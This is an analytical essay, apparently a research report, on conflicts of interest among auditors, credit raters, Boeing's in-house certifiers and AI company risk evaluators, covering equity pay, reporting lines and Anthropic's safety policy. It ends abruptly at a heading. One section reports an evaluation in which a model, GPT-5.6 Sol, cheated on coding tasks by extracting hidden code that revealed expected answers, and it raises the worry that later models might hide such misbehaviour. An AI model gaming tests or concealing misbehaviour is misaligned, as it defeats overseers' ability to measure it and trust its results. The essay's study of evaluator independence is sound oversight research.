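*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, as Moody's already did. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the two no longer differed. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was larger or the bond was of lower quality. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, differences between issuers can't easily explain the result, which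 makes this stronger evidence than most of the work on audit fees.

Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, and reinterpreted the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. This is compatible with bias, because an agency could learn more about borrowers and also favor them. Agencies paid by investors are not a neutral standard either, since investors may prefer overly cautious ratings.

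Two other comparisons, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, make the benign reading harder to accept for later years. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so the difference may reflect how close each team's work was to the sale. But their tasks also differed, which could explain part of it.

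### When reputation restrains an assessor

S&P and Moody's both settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts. These settlements cast doubt on the usual defence of such arrangements, which is that assessors depend on their reputations. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument as it applies to rating agencies. Ratings are worth money only while investors trust them, so an agency should not risk that trust for any single fee.

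Part of the explanation is what the buyer wants from the assessor. Many companies want an auditor whose signature will reassure lenders, so they have some reason to leave an audit firm whose own work gets a bad review. Factories in Gujarat mostly wanted a report that would keep the regulator away, so an audit firm could profit from being known as lenient. The regulator wanted accurate reports but did not choose the auditors. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that audit firms with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

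An evaluator's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the error. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit opinion, investors know who signed the opinion and can sue. A false pollution reading could go unnoticed indefinitely, because ordinarily nobody measured again. Mortgage securities may fall between these cases. Their ratings can look sound for years and then fail together, and a rating agency may lose little business if its main rival made the same mistake. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation works better in markets with a few large firms, but add that in recent American history even very concentrated markets have failed without oversight by a regulator.

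It is less clear how much the risk of lawsuits restrains auditors. That risk is lower in Germany than in English-speaking countries, so if it were the main restraint, German auditors should be more willing to favour clients who pay them for other services. *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, a study of struggling German manufacturers from 2005 to 2009, found no sign of this. Something other than the courts may keep German auditors strict, or going-concern warnings may again be too blunt a measure to detect favouritism.

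Reputation and liability both work through the fear of exposure, which affects what assessors publish. An auditor who issues a warning because she fears a lawsuit may still believe that the company is sound. According to the moral seduction account, this fear should do little to reduce bias, and none of these field studies recorded what the assessors privately thought.

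## Evidence on employees who assess their own employer

An in-house AI evaluator has a single employer, which sets her pay, decides whether to promote her and can dismiss her, while an outside audit firm that loses a client still has others. The evaluator's closest counterpart in auditing is the internal auditor, an employee who examines her own company's accounts, risks and controls (the procedures that guard against error and fraud).

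The Institute of Internal Auditors says in its *Frequently asked questions* that external auditors look mainly at the past, while internal auditors review controls continuously and look ahead. Many internal auditors also advise managers. The institute's standards require "an impartial, unbiased attitude", but the institute also acknowledges that management employs the people who review its performance.

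Some internal auditors report to senior managers and others to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014) cites a survey of European companies in which fewer than half of the chief internal auditors reported to the committee. Managers can put pressure on auditors whose findings they dislike. *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, describes threats of dismissal and even of violence, as well as cuts to audit staff and budgets. It advises auditors that they must sometimes be prepared to leave. For an internal auditor, leaving means giving up a job, whereas an outside firm under the same pressure can drop the client.

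### Judgments that follow the employer's side

Brody and Lowe (2000), in *The New Role of the Internal Auditor*, tested whether internal auditors' judgments depend on their company's role as buyer or seller in an acquisition. That role did influence their judgments, and Brody and Lowe concluded that internal auditors tend to take the position that best serves their employer.

Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, asked internal and external auditors to judge how likely it was that a company's inventory had become obsolete. The auditors advised either the buyer, who would want the inventory written down to help negotiate a lower price, or the seller, who would not. Internal auditors thought obsolescence more likely when they advised the buyer than when they advised the seller. External auditors' answers did not depend on which side they advised.

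Like the auditors in Ricci's experiment, the internal auditors were estimating a fact, not deciding what to demand of a client. But they were acting as advisers, and an adviser may think her job is to make her employer's case. Brody and colleagues suggest that the slant may carry over into audit work, but they did not test this. External auditors can take sides too, since those in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's first experiment approved more of the accounting when they worked for the company.

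Being employed by a company may add to the bias that comes from serving it. Eller describes an experiment by Ahlawat and Lowe (2004) in which internal auditors favoured the company they served, and in-house auditors did so more than those from outside firms. People who choose to work for an accounting firm may differ from company employees in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being employed by the company.

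Employees can also have an interest in defending their own earlier work. In *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, Church and Schneider tested whether internal auditors who had helped design a control system would be reluctant to find fault with it, and found that they remained objective. However, an Australian experiment that Eller cites found that internal auditors who were heavily involved in their company's risk management were less inclined to tell the audit committee when risk management broke down.

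### Bonuses and company stock

Many internal auditors have a financial stake in the results they check. FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) describes a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America. About half of the chief audit executives and 39 percent of audit staff received bonuses based on profit or revenue. According to the survey report, these bonuses did not compromise objectivity. Auditors' own opinions are weak evidence of this, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments recognised only a small part of their bias.

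In a 2003 experiment, Schneider tested how bonuses and stock ownership affect internal auditors. According to Eller, auditors with a bonus tied to the stock price were significantly less likely to report a violation of accounting rules than those with fixed pay or a bonus tied to earnings. Owning the company's stock had no effect. Financial interest alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a shareholder also gains when the price rises.

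A later study looked at a less conspicuous decision, whether to do extra checks when the circumstances called for them. Because few auditors would admit to holding back, the study used a randomised response technique, in which chance determines some of the answers so that no answer exposes the person who gave it. Many internal auditors were reluctant to do the extra checks, but neither incentive pay nor stock ownership affected their reluctance.

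The effect of a bonus may depend on whose performance it rewards. Omar and Stewart found in 2015 that pay based on the company's performance reduced internal auditors' objectivity (cited in Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017, *Incentives for dishonesty*). They found no such effect for pay based on the auditor's own performance, and attributed this to auditors' concern for their job security and long-term careers.

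Balafoutas and colleagues ran an experiment with 95 internal auditors at two professional conferences in Germany. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. The auditor then received the correct answers and another participant's sheet, and reported that person's score. For 50 of the auditors, these reports determined everyone's pay. For the other 45, the researchers calculated the scores that determined pay.

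Each auditor did this under three payment schemes. When auditors were paid only for their own score, they had no reason to misreport anyone else's, and the average reported score (6.07) was close to the true one (5.96). When they competed in pairs and only the higher scorer earned more than a fixed €2, they reported scores 22 percent too low (p = 0.04). When they worked in teams of two and each member earned €1 for every point the team scored, they reported scores 16 percent too high (p = 0.001). The 45 whose reports did not affect pay did not significantly inflate scores under team incentives.

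Under team pay, 35 of the 50 auditors reported their partner's true score, even though lying could earn them more money. Eleven gave their partner a perfect score, which only two partners had earned. Some of the inaccurate reports were probably slips, since seven auditors also reported a wrong score when they had nothing to gain. Most of the rest were knowingly false, because the auditors had the correct answers in front of them and little to interpret. The experiment shows that a small shared payoff can tempt some professional assessors to lie for a teammate, but it provides little evidence on whether such a payoff changes what they believe.

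Bonuses also affect how much external auditors trust internal auditors, whose work they use to plan their own. DeZoort, Houston and Peters (2001), in *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role*, identify bonuses and consulting work as two incentives for internal auditors to bias their evaluations. External auditors charge more where internal auditors' pay depends on company performance, especially if it comes in stock or options, which suggests that they share the concern. The higher fees may reflect suspicion rather than actual bias, and companies that pay their internal auditors in stock may be harder to audit for other reasons.

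### Internal audit as a route into management

Companies often train future managers in internal audit, where they spend a few years learning how the different departments work before moving into a senior job elsewhere in the company. According to Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function*, more than half of companies with an internal audit department recruit for it with this in mind. This creates a conflict of interest. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, described an auditor who has critical findings about the business unit she hopes to join within a year.

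Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors to consider a management policy of recording revenue aggressively. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to support the policy than those who did not.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, found a similar effect among 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry. In an experimental case, the auditors assessed the risks of a major investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed, and made a recommendation. Those in a department that trained future managers gave recommendations closer to what management wanted.

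Eller tested a more serious decision, whether to report a fraud to a superior. He varied whether the internal auditor was being groomed for management and whether the fraud amounted to 30 percent or 1 percent of the company's net income. Participants considered a report less likely if the auditor was being groomed for management, but the size of the fraud made no difference.

It is uncertain whether these auditors changed their minds or only their conduct. In *Discussion of ‘Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised’*, a critique of Rose and colleagues' experiment, Koonce (2013) questioned whether experiments were an appropriate method for the subject. Eller reports that Koonce also argued that simple self-interest and motivated reasoning could explain the result equally well.

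Eller tried to separate motivated reasoning from calculated self-interest by asking participants about the auditor's duty to report. He thought motivated reasoning could make auditors feel less responsible, whereas auditors acting out of self-interest would recognise their duty and neglect it. Participants strongly agreed that the auditor had a responsibility to report, whether or not she was heading for a management position, so Eller favoured self-interest as the explanation.

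Two of his other results make that conclusion less secure. If the auditors were calculating, those on the management track should have expected more personal harm from reporting a large fraud, but Eller found no such difference. The prospect of promotion also made reporting a large fraud seem less urgent to participants, about as urgent as reporting a small one, which looks more like a shift in judgment. Professional rules plainly state the duty to report, so belief in that duty may be the last belief that motivated reasoning could change. Under Kunda's reasonableness constraint, we would expect more movement on a vaguer question, such as how soon to act.

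Some evidence concerns how others see these auditors rather than how the auditors judge. Messier and colleagues found in fee records that external auditors charge more to companies that train managers in internal audit. In an experiment in the same study, external auditors regarded internal auditors in such departments as less objective but no less competent. Senior managers may react more favorably. In a survey of 355 chief audit executives, respondents thought managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors on the management track. A company that stops training managers in internal audit might make its auditors more objective but less influential.

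There is little evidence from real companies on how the practice affects financial reporting. Eller cites research by Christ and colleagues that links it to poorer reporting, but companies that use internal audit this way may differ from others in many other ways.

### Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint some of their own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives remained on the company's payroll. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

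The final report of an investigation by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Perhaps more tellingly, about 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure what employees felt, and employees can feel pressure without giving in to it.

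The committee also documented several occasions when authorised representatives failed to alert the FAA to a possible problem. One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work, and did not tell the FAA. The alert was meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed.

Keeping quiet about a known defect is closer to knowing misreporting than to distorted judgment. But Boeing maintained that the alert was not a safety feature, and a representative who sincerely believed that would not have thought they were concealing anything. It is easier to establish from the committee's report who knew about the alert than what they thought it meant. The report also describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, in which case the original finding was honest but was rejected. The survey cannot separate these failures, because undue pressure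 could lead to any of them.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the appointment of these employees and prohibited Boeing's supervisors from interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised the unit. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

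### Who the assessor answers to

Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the regulator, but their pay and prospects depended on the company. Internal auditors can face a similar conflict if they report to the board's audit committee but hope for promotion from management. Having auditors report to the committee is a common way to counter management's influence, but the experiments only partly support it.

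In Hoos and colleagues' experiment, auditors whose department trained future managers assessed the investment's risks more in line with management's preference if they reported to senior management than if they reported to the board's committee. The reporting line made no significant difference to the risk assessments of auditors whose department did not train future managers. Reporting to the committee therefore seemed to help the auditors whose careers gave them most reason to please management. But the auditors' final recommendations did not follow this pattern. They were more favourable to the investment when they went to the committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected.

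Rose and colleagues varied how much power the board had, including its control over the promotion of internal auditors into senior management, and found that a more powerful audit committee made the auditors less objective. This may be because auditors feel freer to go along with management when they believe a strong committee will catch any mistake. In the Australian research on risk management, a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to make internal auditors more willing to report a breakdown.

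These results give AI companies more reason to worry about an evaluator's career prospects than about her stock. In three experiments, the prospect of promotion moved answers toward management or discouraged reporting, while two studies found no effect of stock ownership. Those two studies may not apply to an employee whose shares are worth many times her salary, and Schneider's result on bonuses is a reason not to rule out the stock price as an influence. Having the evaluator report to the board would remove neither interest if the managers whose model she assesses still decide her pay and her next job.

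## How AI company evaluators differ from auditors in incentives and independence

An in-house AI evaluator has a single employer, as an internal auditor does, but often owns more of the company and works under fewer rules. The table compares both with external auditors, who were the participants in most of the experiments. The last column shows whether each condition should make an AI evaluator more or less inclined than an external auditor to reach the client-preferred conclusion. These are inferences from research on auditors, because nobody appears to have measured the effects inside an AI company. The entries for AI evaluators are based mostly on Anthropic, which disclosed much about its pay and governance when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

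| Condition | External auditor | Internal auditor | In-house AI evaluator | Pull on the AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The audited company, through a firm with other clients | The employer | The employer | Stronger, though the employer also needs accurate results |
| Equity | Independence rules forbid shares in the client | Allowed, and bonuses may depend on profit | Often a large part of pay | Probably stronger |
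| Reporting line | Audit committee of the client's board | Audit committee or senior managers | Senior executives (at Anthropic) | Stronger |
| Career | Promotion in a firm that wants to keep its clients | Often a step into management | Promotion in the company; leaving can mean giving up shares | Stronger for most, weaker for those rich enough to leave |
| Professional standards | Detailed and enforceable | Established, but with weaker enforcement | No established code for the job | Somewhat stronger |
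| Personal liability | Lawsuits against the firm; possible loss of licence | Mainly loss of the job | No licence to lose; lawsuits would mostly target the company | Stronger toward leniency, weaker toward excessive caution |
| Outside review | A regulator inspects audits of listed companies | External auditors and periodic quality reviews | Mostly on terms the company helps to set | Stronger |
| Clarity of criteria | Detailed rules with vague passages | Company procedures and control frameworks | Often vague, with few precedents | Stronger |

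Most of the rows support the same conclusion, but they overlap. For example, the rows on equity and career both cover ways an evaluator could lose money by raising an alarm.

### Who receives the findings

An external audit is mainly for investors and lenders, whereas an AI company uses its evaluators' findings to run its own business. The company's managers therefore have some reason to want the truth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors a failure to manage safety risks could hurt its brand, business and finances. But a company would pay for only part of the harm a catastrophe did to other people, while it bears the whole cost of a delayed launch.

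Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board learns of the decision afterwards and must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

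Anthropic's board is less exposed to commercial interest than most. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in it. But choosing directors is very different from deciding who gets promoted on a testing team, and the experiments on internal auditors suggest that promotion matters.

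Anthropic also promises to share the full report with at least 200 of the evaluators' colleagues, any of whom might spot a weak argument. They are less useful for spotting a bias that comes from working for Anthropic, because they work there too.

### Standards, liability and outside review

Auditors, unlike AI evaluators, belong to a profession with exams, licences and a code of ethics. How much this matters is unclear, because in Garza, Fitzgerald and Smith's study, auditors who identified strongly with their profession were worse at resisting management. The effect of liability is also unclear. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, but these would threaten an individual evaluator much less than the company. She therefore has less to fear from being lenient, but also less reason to overstate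 the danger.

The lack of routine inspection is probably a bigger difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they do corporate accounts. Standards for examining AI systems are only beginning to form, and developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of these examinations.

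Anthropic requires that any external organisation reviewing its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation must not have one either, and they may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. The procedures for drafting the reports set no such limits on the employees who write them. Anthropic evidently thinks that owning shares could make an outside reviewer less candid, and it is hard to see why the risk would be smaller for an employee.

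Anthropic must get a full external review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, so a lenient judgment about the threshold can spare it the review that might have challenged that judgment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand a review even when these conditions aren't met. The inspectors of audit firms, by comparison, inspect audits without waiting for a firm to report that one needs it.

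### Criteria with few precedents

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For new chemical and biological weapons, the question is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The threshold for AI research also requires judgment, though it looks more precise. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one. If models would normally become nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency, a doubled pace would make them 81 times more powerful. The staff must estimate the normal pace and judge whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

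Accounting rules have vague passages too, but auditors can compare a hard case with decades of earlier ones. Clear precedents restrained the auditors in Salterio and Koonce's experiment. AI evaluators have few precedents, and models change so quickly that last year's decision may be of little help with this year's.

### Shares worth far more than a salary

Many Anthropic employees hold options to buy company shares at a fixed price. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, citing the company's filing, reports that by the end of September 2026 these options were worth $119 billion more than they would cost to use. Holders would pay an average of $2.91 a share, while Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83.

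The filing doesn't show how this wealth is divided, and outside estimates disagree. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million in equity and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Sacra, a research firm, counted only shares already earned through service and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Both estimates depend on models, and neither separates evaluators from other staff. But evaluators probably receive substantial equity too, since The Business Times found a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job at Anthropic that called equity "a major component of the total compensation".

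On the first day of trading, the share price rose 17 percent. An employee with $10 million in shares would have gained about $1.7 million on paper that day. A bad result that delayed an important model could presumably lower the price.

Employees can't quickly get rid of this exposure. Those who aren't founders could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the company publishes results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance, often by 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These plans are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also mean an evaluator who finds something alarming will probably still own most of her shares when investors hear about it.

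Giving shares away doesn't entirely remove an evaluator's interest in their price either. According to Mint, employees who joined before mid-May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give. An evaluator who hopes to fund malaria treatment with her shares still has a reason to want a high price, and she may trust that reason more because it is unselfish.

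Equity also affects whether people leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Hill's chief executive said very few employees had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would be giving up. Shares an employee hasn't yet earned give her a reason to stay and keep on good terms with managers, but if she has already sold several million dollars' worth, she has less reason to do either because she can afford to be dismissed.

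The experiments all involved far smaller sums. Equity on this scale may distort judgment a great deal, or it may have little more effect than a small stake.

### The argument over cash pay

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl (2024) proposed that AI companies avoid a conflict of interest by paying risk evaluators in cash. Nearly all AI company staff, he argued, receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing models, so evaluators could lose huge sums by reporting that a model is unsafe.

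One reader of the post favoured cash himself but passed on what he considered the strongest objection to it. First, if an evaluator loses money by giving a warning, colleagues can infer that she means it, because she would hardly accept that loss over a minor worry. Second, evaluators need their colleagues' loyalty. If they are paid like everyone else, other employees will see them as part of the same group rather than a rival faction of safety campaigners, and will be more willing to accept a decision that costs the company money.

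Scholl worries that the evaluator won't recognise the danger or won't report it, while the objection is about whether the company will listen when she does report it. Which matters more depends on where warnings usually fail, and there is little evidence on that. Supporters of the costly-signal argument also don't mention that if equity makes a warning more believable, it makes a reassurance less so, because an evaluator with equity gains when her reassurance is believed. An evaluator whose company keeps releasing models presumably gives many more reassurances than warnings.

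The argument about loyalty has some support from internal auditing, where being on track for management jobs seemed to make auditors more influential but less objective. Loyalty may likewise make a company more willing to listen to an evaluator while changing what she tells it.

Another reader objected to the whole line of reasoning, arguing that evaluators should estimate risk objectively and the company should then take steps it had already decided on. That way, nobody's reaction would depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she has sacrificed. The first reader agreed that this would be ideal but did not expect companies to achieve it.

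Paying evaluators in cash also has practical difficulties. In the discussion of *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, one participant estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. By that estimate, paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. But limiting cash pay to those staff would require the company to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives have more influence over a release than most testers do, and they usually own more shares. A special pay scheme would also make it harder for researchers to move in and out of evaluation work.

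Anthropic's stock market listing makes the proposal more feasible, because evaluators can now sell shares that previously had no public market. A company could require them to sell their shares on a fixed schedule. Only switching future pay to cash would do little to reduce the financial stake of an evaluator who already owns $10 million in shares.

### Joe Carlsmith's account of his own conflict

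Joe Carlsmith described these pressures in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he was about to face them. He is a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character and rules of its model Claude. The conflict is much the same as an evaluator's, though the job is different.

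Carlsmith named money as one source of distortion. He said he might come to rely on a large salary, or hold equity that made him reluctant to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the shares fell, though he acknowledged that some risk would remain. When Scholl asked why he would accept equity, he replied that he would take it for now and might give it up later. He cared about what the money could do for charity, his own freedom and his family, and he noted that even a cash salary can make people reluctant to cause trouble.

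He also worried that the company would be an echo chamber. He had already published many of his views on AI, so other people could compare his later views with them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues. But he declined to promise that his views would not move toward his colleagues', since he might learn something that justified the change. That is reasonable, but drift is hard to detect because people who have merely absorbed their colleagues' assumptions will say they have good reasons for their views, just as people who have learned from their colleagues will.

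In the same discussion, another Anthropic employee who holds equity said that his social and professional surroundings distorted his thinking far more than his shares did. He couldn't recall ever thinking about his equity when he argued internally for something commercially costly. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Moore and colleagues' experiments give both some support, since the agents underestimated their own bias but were biased even when paid a fixed fee. If the employee is right, paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would leave most of the distortion in place.

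### High on ability, low on danger

An auditor's client usually wants the accounts to show a higher profit, but the result an AI company wants depends on the test. It wants high scores on tests of general abilities, such as coding and reasoning, because customers pay for those abilities. It usually wants low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score may require expensive safeguards or a delay. It also wants few signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, such as deceiving users.

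An evaluator who favored her employer would apply different standards to different tests. If a model solved a hard problem once in ten attempts, she might call it proof of ability on a coding test but luck on a weapons test. Hackenbrack and Nelson looked for a similar pattern by giving auditors standards under which the same phrase helped or hurt the client, and researchers could test evaluators in a similar way. An evaluator who is too impressed by AI would overrate the model on both tests.

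However, a model's useful abilities are often dangerous too. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair a network or break into it. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can be good publicity for developers, because a model that poses a risk in biology or cybersecurity must also be powerful. Developers can promote such results by featuring them in system cards and choosing which outside testers get access. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, observes that Anthropic's pitch to investors was that its technology might transform the economy and might also end humanity.

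The commercially preferred result also depends on its consequences. An alarming result that has no consequences costs the company little and may attract attention, while one that stops a launch is expensive. Anthropic, for example, has already committed to maintaining its protections against the making of known chemical and biological weapons, so deciding that another model has reached that threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5, adds little to its costs. The incentive to give a low score should be strongest at the next threshold up, where the company would have to do something new.

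Evaluators may also be biased toward alarm. Many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they were worried, and Carlsmith thinks their concentration at Anthropic is a real concern. He described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than he believed was typical at the company. An evaluator with such worries might interpret an ambiguous result in the most alarming way. Her bias might offset a colleague's commercial bias, but nothing ensures that the two are equal in size, so the verdict could depend on who was on the team.

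Worry about AI can also lead people to the conclusion that serves a company's commercial interests. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because it does useful things that other AI companies would be less likely to do. Anthropic justifies its policy by arguing, similarly, that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An evaluator who accepts this can see delay as dangerous in itself. The argument may be correct, but it gives her a respectable reason to reach a conclusion that also benefits her employer. Auditors who fear that a warning will bankrupt a struggling client are in a similar position.

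### One model, three estimates

Even unbiased evaluators can get very different answers from the same data. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

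Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
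| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each scoring rule has some justification. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest figure, and it makes sense because a model that breaks the rules hasn't done the task. But breaking out of a test environment takes skill, and someone worried about danger might not want to score it as zero. Leaving out the cheating avoids the question but discards much of the evidence on the longest tasks. The choice also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

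METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it by judgment after its main measurement had failed.

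None of this suggests that METR was biased, since it published all three figures and its usual rule was in place before it evaluated Sol. But an in-house evaluator who preferred a low figure could report only the first and truthfully say that she had followed standard practice. If she were writing about the model's general ability, she could argue just as sincerely that the standard rule understated it.

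The cheating can be interpreted in opposite ways. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to hide it. An evaluator looking for reassurance could ignore this second point and treat frequent misbehaviour as evidence that the monitoring works and rare misbehaviour as evidence that the model is safe.

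Although METR is an external evaluator, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its evaluation before publication. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

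### What a small bias could do: an illustration

The experiments found fairly small shifts in judgment. A simple, purely illustrative calculation gives an idea of what such a shift might mean for an AI company. In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, auditors approved 21 percent of the accounting when they worked for an investor and 29 percent when they worked for the company.

Suppose that an evaluator's impression of a model's safety varies between occasions, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that she calls the model safe whenever her impression exceeds a fixed cut-off. She will call it safe 21 percent of the time if the cut-off is 0.806 standard deviations above her average impression, and 29 percent of the time if it is 0.553 above. The employer's influence is the difference, about 0.25 standard deviations. The table applies the same shift to other cases.

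| Who decides, and how the evidence looks | Chance of "safe" without the bias | Chance of "safe" with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, evenly balanced | 50% | 60% |
| One evaluator, strong signs of danger | 5% | 8% |
| Majority of five, evenly balanced | 50% | 68% |
| Majority of five, strong signs of danger | 0.1% | 0.5% |

For a single evaluator, the bias changes the largest share of decisions when the evidence is evenly balanced. In 20 such decisions, she would choose "safe" two more times than she would without the bias. When the signs of danger are strong, she would still usually report them, but the number of dangers she missed would rise by more than half.

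If five evaluators each have a 60 percent chance of saying "safe", a majority of them will say it 68 percent of the time. With 25 evaluators, that rises to about 85 percent. A majority vote cancels out errors that differ between evaluators, but it strengthens the effect of a bias they all share. A panel of five still helps when the signs of danger are strong, because at least three of the five evaluators would have to miss them.

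The calculation assumes that AI evaluators are as biased as auditors and that the bias is the same at every level of evidence, though it may well be smaller when the evidence is clear. It also assumes that the investor's auditors were unbiased, though they may have been unusually cautious. Finally, it assumes that the five evaluators judge independently apart from their shared bias. If they all followed the first to speak, the panel would say "safe" 60 percent of the time, the same as a single evaluator. The experimental result was also imprecise. Judging roughly from its p-value, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the size used here, so a single evaluator could call an evenly balanced case "safe" anywhere from about 51 to 69 percent of the time.

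## What the published record of AI company evaluations shows

Nobody appears to have run an experiment or a survey on how AI company evaluators reach their judgments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still leaves the effect of bias and conflicts of interest on AI evaluators to future research, and suggests building on the work on auditors. One obstacle is that industry staff are hard to recruit, which is partly why *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, had few participants.

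The remaining evidence is in the documents that companies and their outside reviewers publish. The verdicts in them rarely get a disinterested second check like the back-checks in Gujarat, so readers usually can't tell whether a suspicious-looking verdict is sound or a reassuring one is biased.

### Staff surveys on whether a model could replace a researcher

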